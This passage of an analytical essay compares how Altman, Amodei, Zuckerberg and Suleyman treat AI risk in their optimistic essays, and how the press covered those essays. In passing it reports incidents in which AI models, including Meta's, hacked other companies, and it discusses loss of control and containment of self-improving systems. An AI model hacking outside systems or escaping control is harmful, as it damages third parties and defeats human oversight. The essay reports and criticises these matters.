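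Altman's worry that scarce AI would go mostly to the rich is reasonable, because people with money usually get scarce, useful things first. But he assumes that AI is good to have. If a more powerful system might escape its makers' control, a shortage of chips would offer some protection, and in February 2023 Altman himself thought that developers might need to limit the growth of computing power. He could consistently support limiting the computing power used to train new models while expanding the supply for running models already known to be safe, but he doesn't make that distinction in *The Intelligence Age*. His remedy for inequality, more computing power, is also what his company needs to grow.

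Altman doesn't mention loss of control in "The Intelligence Age", and the words "safety", "alignment" and "control" don't appear in the essay. He writes of "extremely high-stakes challenges" and says that we owe it to ourselves to work out how to navigate the risks, but he doesn't say what they are. His only example of a downside is disruption in the labour market, which he quickly plays down by saying that most jobs will change more slowly than people think and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

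### How long is "a few thousand days"?

Altman's most famous sentence gives a date in an unusual unit, "a few thousand days". Counting from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038, so two readers who disagree about how many "a few" is can easily differ by eight years.

"A few thousand days" sounds sooner than "six to fourteen years", though it means about the same. Altman hedges the prediction twice, saying only that superintelligence is possible in that time and that it may take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there". Even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2038, nobody could prove the prediction wrong.

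Altman later shortened his timeline. According to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 there might be more intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside them. That is about 1,560 days after he published *The Intelligence Age*. He said he could be wrong about this, too.

### Three Observations, February 2025

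In his January 2025 post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence. He also admitted that the company had no idea at the start that it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". A month later, in *Three Observations*, he argued that investors should keep providing it.

Altman's first observation, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, is bad news for investors if taken alone. It means that each equal step in intelligence requires many times more resources than the one before. Whether the spending is justified depends on how much value each step adds.

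The table shows this with made-up numbers. Each step takes ten times the resources of the last, and value starts at 1.

| Steps of intelligence gained | Resources needed | Value if each step adds 1 | Value if each step multiplies it by 10 | Value if the multiplier itself doubles (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

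If each step adds a fixed amount of value, more spending soon makes no sense. If each step multiplies value by ten, value just keeps up with spending. If the multiplier itself keeps growing, value eventually overtakes spending, whatever the starting multiplier. Altman's third observation, that value is "super-exponential", can justify exponentially growing investment only if it means something like the growing multiplier in the last column.

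Even if Altman is right about the value of AI, investors might not get much of it. He calls it "socioeconomic" value, which includes benefits to people who pay nothing. He also suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, an invention whose gains spread so widely that we don't think much about the companies that make it. That would be good for the world, but it would weaken his case for investors to spend exponentially more.

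Altman promises at the end of the essay that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. The arithmetic nearly works. If the cost of AI falls tenfold a year for ten years, it falls by a factor of ten billion, and the world had about eight billion people in 2025. The money that buys one person's worth of AI thinking at the start would buy a whole planet's worth at the end. This assumes that AI in 2025 could replace a person's thinking and that the trend lasts for a decade, and he shows neither.

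Altman names more dangers here than he did in *The Intelligence Age*, mostly about who holds power. He writes that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He is open to a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but he doesn't say how large it would be or who would pay for it. His American Equity Fund, proposed in 2021, would have given citizens a share of companies and land, and so part of the wealth AI created. A compute budget would give them use of AI itself, which might be worth a lot to someone with a business idea and much less to someone who needs to pay rent. Altman also writes that simply driving down the cost of intelligence might achieve the same goal.

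Altman expects safety to require some unpopular limits, but he wants the general direction to be towards giving individuals more control over AI, including by making more models open. The other likely path he sees is that authoritarian governments use AI for mass surveillance and take away people's autonomy. If these were the only two paths, a reader who dislikes surveillance should favour fewer restrictions. But a democracy could restrict access to dangerous capabilities without watching its citizens, or distribute AI freely and still spy on them. Altman uses "loss of autonomy" here to mean government control of people, and he doesn't discuss people losing control of AI.

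### The Gentle Singularity, June 2025

Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The singularity of the title is, in discussions of AI, a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Taken literally, his opening means that it's too late to decide whether to go ahead.

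Altman gives several reasons to think that takeoff has begun. He says researchers have already found the hardest scientific insights, those behind models such as GPT-4 and o3. Scientists say that AI makes them two or three times more productive. AI also speeds up AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still do much of the work. Money from AI pays for more data centres, which produce more AI. Later, robots could build other robots and chip factories. As machines take over building data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

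The first two reasons describe progress that has already happened and might still slow down. The argument for a takeoff depends on the loops, which had barely started in June 2025, as Altman acknowledged with the word "larval".

Altman gives two reasons to expect a gentle transition. The first is that people get used to things quickly. A machine that writes a beautiful paragraph amazes them for a while, and then they wonder when it will write a novel. The second is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of an exponential curve, which has the same shape wherever you stand on it. But an exponential curve also has a fixed doubling time, and the loops Altman describes would shorten it. He writes that if AI can do a decade's research in a month, the rate of progress will be "quite different", but retraining for a new job or passing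 a law would still take years. His example of successful adjustment is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which took generations.

Much of this material was already in Altman's 2015 posts, where he presented it as frightening. He wrote then that vertical progress was how "things could get out of control very quickly", and that self-improvement was the reason nobody could be confident that the danger was far away. In 2025 he describes the vertical curve as an illusion of perspective and self-improvement as the source of abundance. He had also mentioned a gentle version in a parenthesis in 2015, and ten years later he based an essay on it. In February 2023 he wrote that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important, but he says nothing about slowing down in the essay in which he announces that takeoff has started.

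Even sympathetic readers noticed that Altman was trying to persuade them. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter in favour of faster growth, pointed out that Altman is hardly disinterested and that his essay's title suggests a change that will be big but manageable, "even mundane". Altman also has a stake in energy, the other thing he says will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He first invested in the fusion company Helion in 2014, and in 2021 he wrote on the same blog that he was delighted to invest more. He doesn't mention Helion in any of the four abundance essays.

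*The Gentle Singularity* is the only one of the four essays in which Altman treats alignment as a problem to solve. In the fifth paragraph, he warns that a small misalignment multiplied across a very large number of users could cause harm, even if no machine seizes power.

Near the end he proposes a two-step plan. The first is to solve alignment, meaning to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at predicting what will keep people scrolling and shows it to them against their own long-term wishes. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expects society to make mistakes, some of them serious, and to learn from them.

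The order of the steps matters because a society has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. Altman doesn't say how anyone would know that the first step was complete, or what OpenAI would do if a competitor skipped it. People who work on catastrophic risk criticised the plan on similar grounds. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to convince readers everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine", which was nearly Altman's own view in 2015.

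Altman is also reassuring about one of AI's present harms, its use of electricity and water. He says in a parenthesis that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. He gives no source or method for either number. Per-query figures also don't account for growth in the number of queries, which he hopes will be large.

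### Abundant Intelligence, September 2025

Altman published *Abundant Intelligence* exactly a year after *The Intelligence Age*, condensing the same argument to a page. He writes that AI use is growing astonishingly fast, and that access to AI will drive the economy and may one day be considered a human right. He concludes that the world needs far more computing power, and says OpenAI wants to create "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

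Altman writes that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. If computing power is limited, he argues, somebody has to decide which comes first, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

Altman hedges the claim with "maybe" but doesn't explain where the 10-gigawatt figure comes from or why that amount would cure cancer. The choice is also less painful than it looks, because at a gigawatt a week the factory could supply the first project in ten weeks and the second in another ten. Since Altman says it will take years to reach that pace, the delay before then matters much more than the order of the two projects. A cancer researcher might add that biology has its own delays, which Amodei had already discussed for several pages and Altman leaves out.

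In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman doesn't mention any danger from AI itself. The bad outcomes he describes are a shortage of computing power and an America that builds more slowly than its rivals. In 2015 he thought America's lead was large enough to survive some regulation. He asks for construction, much of it in the United States, and promises news about partners and financing. He also says he wants computing power both to run existing models and "to keep making them better and better". That rules out the charitable reading of *The Intelligence Age*, in which he wanted more computing power only for models that were already safe.

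Altman was still thinking about harm. A week later, on the same blog, he announced Sora 2, a model for making videos, and an app for sharing them. He wrote that his team felt "some trepidation", and named addiction, bullying and the possibility that everyone would end up hooked on a feed of AI-generated slop. He promised that OpenAI would stop offering the app if most users' lives didn't get better and the company couldn't fix it. In this case, he was much more specific about the dangers of a video app than about those of superintelligence.

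### Why the dangers shrank, and what came back

One possible explanation is that Altman learned something between 2015 and 2025. In 2015 he was guessing about machines that didn't exist. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and he could point out that the world had coped. He has long argued that releasing AI gradually lets society adapt, and in New Delhi he said that this had worked "surprisingly well so far", according to CIOL. This is a reason to worry less about some dangers, such as a sudden shock to an unprepared public, but a weaker reason to worry less about superintelligence, which nobody had released. He doesn't make this argument in any of the four essays, so a reader who remembers the 2015 posts never learns why he stopped mentioning what he then considered the greatest threat to humanity.

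Another possible explanation is that he needed money. OpenAI did not exist when he called for regulation, but by *Abundant Intelligence* he wanted a gigawatt of new infrastructure a week, and an essay about extinction is a poor way to ask for that. His requests for computing power grew more concrete from one essay to the next, but he wrote more about risk in June 2025 than in September 2024.

His statements to other audiences also suggest that he had not simply stopped worrying. In October 2025, less than a month after *Abundant Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI deliberately taking over (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). In New Delhi he talked about biological models that anyone could download and misuse. He also warned against concentrated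 power, saying that some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer" but that we shouldn't.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Altman described to his staff three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists them: an international body could inspect the most advanced developers, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman preferred the international body and rejected the single winner. He also said that the industry had too few workable ideas for a speed limit, and that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while everyone tried to agree. The account is second-hand and rests on two unnamed people who knew what he had said. But it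 fits his public statements, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed readers to a podcast from the following week on why Altman opposes a single superintelligence.

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called for it again in New Delhi in February 2026. It doesn't appear in any of the four abundance essays.

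## Zuckerberg's letter, and where the three companies' leaders place risk

Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence* seven weeks after Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* noted that the letter appeared hours before Meta's earnings call. Zuckerberg hadn't signed the 2023 extinction statement, so he wasn't dropping a warning he had once endorsed. Only one paragraph of the letter discusses the dangers that superintelligence itself might bring.

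### An assistant for each person

Zuckerberg starts with evidence that superintelligence is near. He writes that Meta has begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, but he doesn't say which systems or what they improved. He then assumes that someone will build superintelligence and asks what people should use it for.

Zuckerberg writes that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology has since freed most people for other work and given them more time for culture, relationships and enjoying life. He expects this to continue, and he thinks abundance may matter less than an assistant that helps each user reach goals, make things and be a better friend. He also predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and that glasses will become their main computers. Microsoft and Google sell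 productivity software, and Meta owns Instagram and WhatsApp, where people create and connect, so he is also predicting that customers will move towards Meta.

In his first sentence, Zuckerberg presents AI self-improvement, which had alarmed Altman in 2015, as good news. He turns to safety nine paragraphs later and doesn't connect it to self-improvement.

In the seventh paragraph of Meta's text of the letter, Zuckerberg writes that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. He names nobody, though OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Neither Altman nor Amodei recommends a dole in his essays. Altman had written in June that AI would be "extremely personalized", and in February that he wanted more individual empowerment, which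 is close to Zuckerberg's own slogan. Amodei comes closest to what Zuckerberg describes. He imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, but he offers this as one possibility among several and warns that all of them have problems.

Zuckerberg's contrast between empowering people and replacing them is also less sharp than he suggests. Suppose an assistant lets one accountant do the work of five. She has gained power over her work, but her employer can now either serve five times as many clients or dismiss her four colleagues, depending mostly on how much accounting people want to buy. If the assistant learns to do the whole job, the employer may not need her either. Meta can't prevent this by selling the assistant to her instead of to the firm. Amodei at least argued that people would stay employed for a while doing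 the parts of their jobs that AI can't, whereas Zuckerberg gives no reason to expect that people will still have paid work.

Zuckerberg's case is stronger outside paid work. Someone who wants to learn the piano or start a small business would gain from an assistant that served those aims, and might prefer it to a cheque from a distant institution. But the assistant would have to serve those aims even when Meta would earn more by serving other ones. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had just used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, and Zuckerberg runs some of the largest feeds in the world. He promises AI that "knows us deeply" and sees and hears what its user does, but he doesn't mention privacy or explain what would stop the new product from competing for attention as Meta's feeds do.

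### The change on open models

Meta uses "open-sourcing" an AI model to mean publishing the trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Once people have copies, the company can't recall them or monitor what people do with them.

In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued for releasing AI models openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that developers wanted models they could adapt and control, and that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it didn't make its living by selling access to them. He also thought open models would be safer, because outsiders could inspect them for faults and because, if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could hold off bad actors with less.

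A year later he gives safety as a reason to hold models back. In the tenth paragraph of *Personal Superintelligence* he writes that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible, but that it will raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta must be careful about what it open-sources. He then returns to the older argument and says that a free society needs to empower people as much as possible. He doesn't name the concerns or say how Meta would weigh them against freedom.

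Journalists noticed the change at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) called it a pullback, and Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, wrote that Zuckerberg had "smuggled" it into the letter. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open, a natural reading that goes slightly beyond his words. The change is also smaller than it looks, because he had said in a 2024 podcast interview that Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. In 2025 he put that exception in a public manifesto and left out most of the case for openness.

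Commercial interest could explain the change just as well as safety does. The more Meta spends on a model, the weaker the argument that it loses little by giving the model away. The phrase "novel safety concerns" could justify closing almost any model. If Zuckerberg had named a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, readers could have checked whether Meta held back the models that posed it.

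Zuckerberg addressed some of this in August 2026, in a letter of about 6,500 words. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* gives its title as *The Future is for Everyone* and quotes him as calling "balance of power" the foundation of safety. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he thinks the biggest risk is that one government or other body gets too much control over AI. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source" in the letter. His 2025 letter uses "open source" once and doesn't mention "balance of power".

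He also returned to open models. On the day of the new letter, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) reported that Meta planned further open releases and that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for powerful models, a judgment he had left to Meta alone in 2025. The balance-of-power argument still doesn't address every danger. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. Giving many people such a model would spread power but also make an accident more likely.

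### Counting the paragraphs

The table below covers the four of the six essays that are most useful to compare, because in each one the leader gives at least a general picture of the future. Every paragraph and list item in the main text counts once, except the bare list of five topics in Amodei's introduction. Headings, footnotes and acknowledgements don't count. A paragraph is mainly about danger if at least half of its sentences name a harm that AI might bring or a way to prevent or repair one. Reassurance doesn't count toward that half, but harm from a shortage of AI does, because Altman presents it as a danger.

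The first figure in the third column covers clear cases, and the second adds borderline ones.

| Text | Where danger first appears | Paragraphs mainly about danger | Dangers named | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Paragraph 1 of 128, unspecified | 8 to 14 (6–11%) | Misuse by autocrats, concentrated power, unequal access, jobs; loss of control only in a parenthesis | A lead for democracies, wider access, a new kind of economy | Democratic governments, AI companies, citizens |
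| *The Intelligence Age* | Paragraph 15 of 20 | 2 to 3 (10–15%) | Scarcity, wars over AI, AI mostly for the rich, jobs | More chips and energy | "We", undefined |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Paragraph 5 of 28, in half a sentence | 2 to 5 (7–18%) | Misaligned AI, jobs, concentrated power | Solve alignment, then spread access | The AI industry, with society setting limits |
| *Personal Superintelligence* | Paragraph 7 of 12 for rivals' plans, 10 for AI itself | 1 to 3 (8–25%) | Replacement of workers, central control, unnamed safety concerns | Personal AI, care over open models | Meta |

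In two of Amodei's six borderline paragraphs, his opening and his remarks on leverage, he writes about risks without naming any. Two more concern inequality, and in the last two he describes what democracies might do with their lead. The borderline paragraph in *The Intelligence Age* is the one on jobs, which starts with downsides and turns into reassurance. The borderline passages in *The Gentle Singularity* are the early sentence on misalignment, the passage on whole classes of jobs disappearing, and the proposal to spread superintelligence widely. Those in Zuckerberg's letter are the paragraph about the dole and the closing choice between empowerment and replacement.

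When only the clear cases are counted, the shares for all four texts fall between 6% and 10%, and Amodei, who is known for his warnings, has the lowest. With the borderline cases added, the ranges overlap too much to rank the authors by share. The low shares are unsurprising because these essays are about benefits.

A low share of paragraphs can also amount to a lot of text. Amodei's eight clear paragraphs total about 1,000 words, well over one and a half times the length of Zuckerberg's whole letter. Zuckerberg's one clear paragraph has 61 words, only 26 of them about danger. His share is still higher than Amodei's because his letter has only twelve paragraphs, so one makes up 8%.

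The position of the first danger is misleading in a different way, because Amodei comes first in the table for his opening sentence but then sets risk aside. The first harm he discusses is unequal access to AI's benefits, in paragraph 88, more than two thirds of the way through. By this measure he is nearly as late as Altman in *The Intelligence Age*.

The result for *The Intelligence Age* depends heavily on counting scarcity of AI as a risk. If only harms from having AI counted, just one paragraph would clearly qualify, the one on unspecified high-stakes challenges. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) highlighted Altman's admission there that "It will not be an entirely positive story".

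Placing a risk late in an essay can affect how people read the essay. Losey's *Can AI Really Save the Future?* goes through *The Intelligence Age* paragraph by paragraph for an audience of lawyers. At the fifth paragraph, on shared prosperity, Losey calls a widening gap between rich and poor "the unmentioned risk here." He cites figures showing that the richest 1% of American households held 30.2% of the country's wealth in 2024, while the bottom half held 2.5%. Ten paragraphs later, Altman worries that the rich will be the main users of AI if there isn't enough of it, but building more data centres wouldn't settle Losey's concern, which is who would own AI.

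The count also doesn't measure whether a remedy is good. Amodei's entente plan counts as a paragraph about danger, although a reader who fears a race between countries might think the plan increases the danger.

### Obstacle, step or product policy

The leaders differ more in the last two columns than in the numbers. Amodei treats danger as an obstacle to the benefits, calling the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. This implies that the future won't arrive unless people deal with the risks. He also leaves much of the work to people outside the AI companies. The Decoder, contrasting him with Altman, found that government intervention and international cooperation play a central role in Amodei's essay.

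In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman treats danger as a problem to solve along the way, since solving alignment is the first half of his two-part plan. This order suggests that alignment will be solved, and Altman doesn't discuss what should happen if nobody can solve it. He gives the public a role by asking society to start deciding what limits AI should respect, but he names no institution to make those decisions. *The Intelligence Age* fits this description less well, because the obstacle in that essay is scarcity.

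Zuckerberg treats the danger from AI itself as a matter of product policy. The "we" who must be rigorous about risks is Meta, and the only decision he mentions is which models to release. Users can choose Meta's assistant or someone else's, but they have no part in deciding what is safe. He presents the social danger, that AI will replace workers, as a choice for all of society, and then ends the letter by describing what Meta will build.

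The differences matter because each author implies a different response if the danger turns out to be worse than expected. If the risk is an obstacle, the benefits may have to wait. If it is a step, developers should presumably spend longer on it. If it is a matter of product policy, Meta can decline to release a model, though that model could still do harm inside the company or through Meta's own products. None of the authors spells this out, and the contrast rests on a few sentences in each text. Amodei also weakens his own position by assuming that people have already overcome the obstacle, though he tells readers he is making that assumption.

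### Suleyman puts the limits first

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a new superintelligence team with an essay that puts risks before benefits, the reverse of the usual order. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that developers should avoid harm first and accelerate second, and that "the order is key". He devotes a section to containment, meaning securing and controlling an AI system, before he describes what AI might do for medicine and energy. He argues that a system that keeps improving itself would need containing again and again, and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they would guarantee such a system's safety. His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", a set of systems for particular fields with limits on how far they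 can act alone. His example is a medical system that, according to Microsoft, solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

Narrower systems are probably easier to control, since a program that only diagnoses patients has fewer ways to cause trouble. But the first application on Suleyman's list is a companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and daily life, which is about as general as Zuckerberg's assistant. Suleyman also promises that humanist superintelligence will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", after explaining that nobody knows how to guarantee this. He admits that developers of less safe systems may move faster, and says overcoming this will take coordination between companies and governments.

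Suleyman's essay also served a company entering the competition late. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, until the two renegotiated. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented Microsoft's new superintelligence team as a sign that the company meant to catch up. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti understood him to be putting human control ahead of maximum capability. A reader who shared *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong expected others to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing" but thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future. Another reader distrusted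 his claim that humans matter more than AI, fearing that he would use it to dismiss concern for the welfare of digital minds.

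## How news media reported the essays

News reports on *The Intelligence Age* usually led with Altman's timeline for superintelligence. Morris, writing for Fortune, opened with Altman's view that AI could become smarter than people sooner than many expect, then converted the "few thousand days" into years. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) includes both "few thousand days" and "massive prosperity" in its first sentence. *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, from the German technology site heise online, starts with prosperity and gives the timeline only near the end.

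Reporters covering *Machines of Loving Grace* led with the cures, the money or both. The Verge's headline, as given by eDiscovery Today, said Anthropic's CEO "thinks AI will lead to a utopia — he just needs $7 billion first". Quartz opened with a similar joke. Windows Central described a century of medical breakthroughs in a decade, then turned to the cost of data centres. Sherwood News instead began, "The leaders of AI companies could use an editor." Fast Company had the friendliest headline, *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024), and its article started by contrasting Amodei with both "doomers" and showmen such as Altman.

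In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that AI systems able to work out "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas* (Digital Watch) and *Sam Altman Vision* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) both led with that prediction. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) led instead with Altman's claim that the takeoff had started.

The headlines on Zuckerberg's letter varied more. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why his pitch felt so underwhelming. Windows Central stressed in its headline that he wasn't trying to replace anyone, and Bellan's headline was about Meta keeping some of its models closed.

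Some outlets misreported Amodei's claims. In its summary of The Verge's report, eDiscovery Today listed uploading your mind to the cloud among the things he thought AI could do, but Amodei had set that subject aside and doubted it would happen within his five-to-ten-year timeframe. Windows Central reported that he claimed AGI might be a "fireproof" way to relieve poverty, though he was much less confident about poverty than about biology. Fast Company understated his hopes, reporting that breakthroughs like CRISPR might come every 10 years instead of every 100, when he had hoped for at least ten a year.

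### Which warnings reached readers

The table compares the openings of nine reports and reviews with the dangers their writers took from the essay. It leaves out dangers the writers raised themselves.

| Report | Essay | Opening point | Dangers taken from the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | *The Intelligence Age* | AI may soon be smarter than people | Jobs |
| SiliconANGLE | *The Intelligence Age* | The date and prosperity | Jobs, unnamed risks |
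| heise online | *The Intelligence Age* | Prosperity | Wars over scarce AI, AI mostly for the rich, jobs, unnamed risks |
| Quartz | *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI can solve everything, given billions of dollars | Unnamed risks |
| Sherwood News | *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI leaders need an editor | People who refuse the technology |
| Fast Company | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei is worth hearing | None, only obstacles that could slow progress |
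| The Decoder | *Three Observations* | Altman lacks Amodei's vision | Capital gaining over labour, mass surveillance |
| Kahn | *The Gentle Singularity* | The takeoff has started | None |
| Goldman | *Personal Superintelligence* | Meta wants superintelligence for everyone | Unnamed safety concerns, replacement of workers |

The essays' warnings about jobs and unspecified risks were the most likely to appear in news reports. Amodei gave more space to authoritarian power than to any other danger, but none of the three reports on his essay mentions it. Quartz quoted his hope for a "renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights" and included his condition that everything goes right, but omitted his admission that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, an article about Altman published four months later, did include that admission.

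Kahn and the sympathetic newsletter *Faster, Please!* also left out Altman's plan to solve alignment first, though the newsletter did report his remark about whole classes of jobs going away. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that published long extracts, included his warning about misalignment.

Hostile writers left out the warning too. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up *The Gentle Singularity* as a claim that AI is "all upside", with no real downsides because people get used to things. This exaggerates, but not by much, since Altman spends only a few paragraphs on danger.

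Nine articles can't represent the whole press, and even a perfect sample would show only which message reached readers, not how they interpreted it. Coverage of Amodei's 2026 essay is a useful comparison because this time he wrote mainly about danger. Axios headlined its article "Anthropic's warning to the world". Fortune (2026) opened with his suggestion that powerful AI may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Reporters seem to have repeated whatever the author stressed. Where an essay places its warnings therefore matters more, because a few lines about risk in a long essay may not reach people who only see the news.

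Bellan's report on Zuckerberg's essay is an exception. She based her headline on a few words in the tenth of the essay's twelve paragraphs because they signalled a change in what Meta would release. Reporters can evidently still pick up a warning late in an essay if it comes with a decision.

### The essays as marketing

Journalists used the words hype and marketing for several different accusations. The Verge accused Altman of persuading without proof. Its report, copied on The Verge Today (2024), calls his approach "brilliant marketing" and says he paints a utopia, hints at an end to death, hunger and poverty, and then asks for capital and the removal of "redundant guardrails". The criticism about proof is fair, since Altman asserts most of his benefits in a sentence each. But the report is unfair about guardrails, because *The Intelligence Age* asks for chips and energy and doesn't mention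 removing any safeguards. SiliconANGLE quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who similarly called the essay "a sales piece, not a work of science", though the reporter remarked that Altman hadn't claimed it was science.

TechCrunch criticized *The Gentle Singularity* as typical of Altman, who promotes AGI and says OpenAI is close to it while playing down how much its arrival will change. This combination is convenient because investors can hear that AGI is near while everyone else hears that life will go on as usual. It could also be true, since people got used to electricity even though it changed almost everything. But it is hard to check a forecast that a change will be enormous and won't feel that way.

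The Decoder read Altman's *Three Observations* as "a soothing pill for investors". It pointed to events since Amodei's essay, including the launch of Stargate, an enormous American data-centre project, and the fall in share prices after DeepSeek's success. Investors had new reasons to wonder whether spending on AI would continue, and Altman told them that it should. The Decoder also raised an objection that doesn't depend on his motives. Altman wants to give everyone access to "unlimited genius", but good ideas often fail because political or economic institutions resist them. Even if everyone had the same genius, people who own land, companies and newspapers would find it much easier to act on its advice. The Decoder therefore called his vision of equality naive, though it also found it inspiring.

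Goldman complained that Zuckerberg had promised too little. Meta had just agreed to a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI, was offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and planned to spend tens of billions a year on infrastructure. Yet Zuckerberg described an assistant in a pair of glasses that helps you be a better friend. Goldman connected this vision to Meta's business of keeping people engaged and selling advertisements, and asked, "Shouldn't Meta at least nod to, say, curing cancer?"

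Reporters accused Altman and Amodei of salesmanship for promising cures, but when Zuckerberg left cures out, a reporter asked where they were. Her question is reasonable if she means that the spending doesn't match the stated purpose. One article doesn't prove that the press rewards big promises, but an executive who read all of this coverage would find no reason in it to promise less.

Commentators have also described both Amodei's hopeful essay and his gloomy ones as marketing. Erik Davis (2026), who writes the newsletter *Burning Shore*, recalled that some readers had taken *Machines of Loving Grace* as the baldest AI hype yet, and others as reassurance for investors who disliked Anthropic's reputation as "the AI hand-wringer". When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, Davis found cynics dismissing the call as hype for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Kahn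 thought the January 2026 essay was as much marketing as prophecy, though not insincere. The marketing label doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt if it applies equally to promises of cures, warnings of disaster and calls for a slowdown.

In an essay that Infobae published in Spanish as *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), David Streitfeld of The New York Times writes that there is no doubt Amodei is sincere. He still reads Amodei's essays as a chronicle of Silicon Valley's changing methods for selling its product to a public that is both attracted and horrified. His best example is regulation. In January 2026, Amodei warned that rules can backfire and quickly go out of date. In June, after the Trump administration had asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for approval, Amodei said he was grateful.

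The dates fit Streitfeld's account, but the change was smaller than he suggests, because in January Amodei had already left room for stronger rules. Streitfeld is less careful elsewhere. He writes that politics as a means of controlling people's lives is missing from Amodei's essays, but Amodei discusses surveillance and propaganda at length in both of the long ones. He also cites a 1965 Time cover story on the coming "computer society", in which an expert predicted that the new machines would have a social impact of incredible proportions. Streitfeld comments, "That didn't happen," though the widespread use of smartphones suggests that it did.

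### Reporters who took the forecasts seriously

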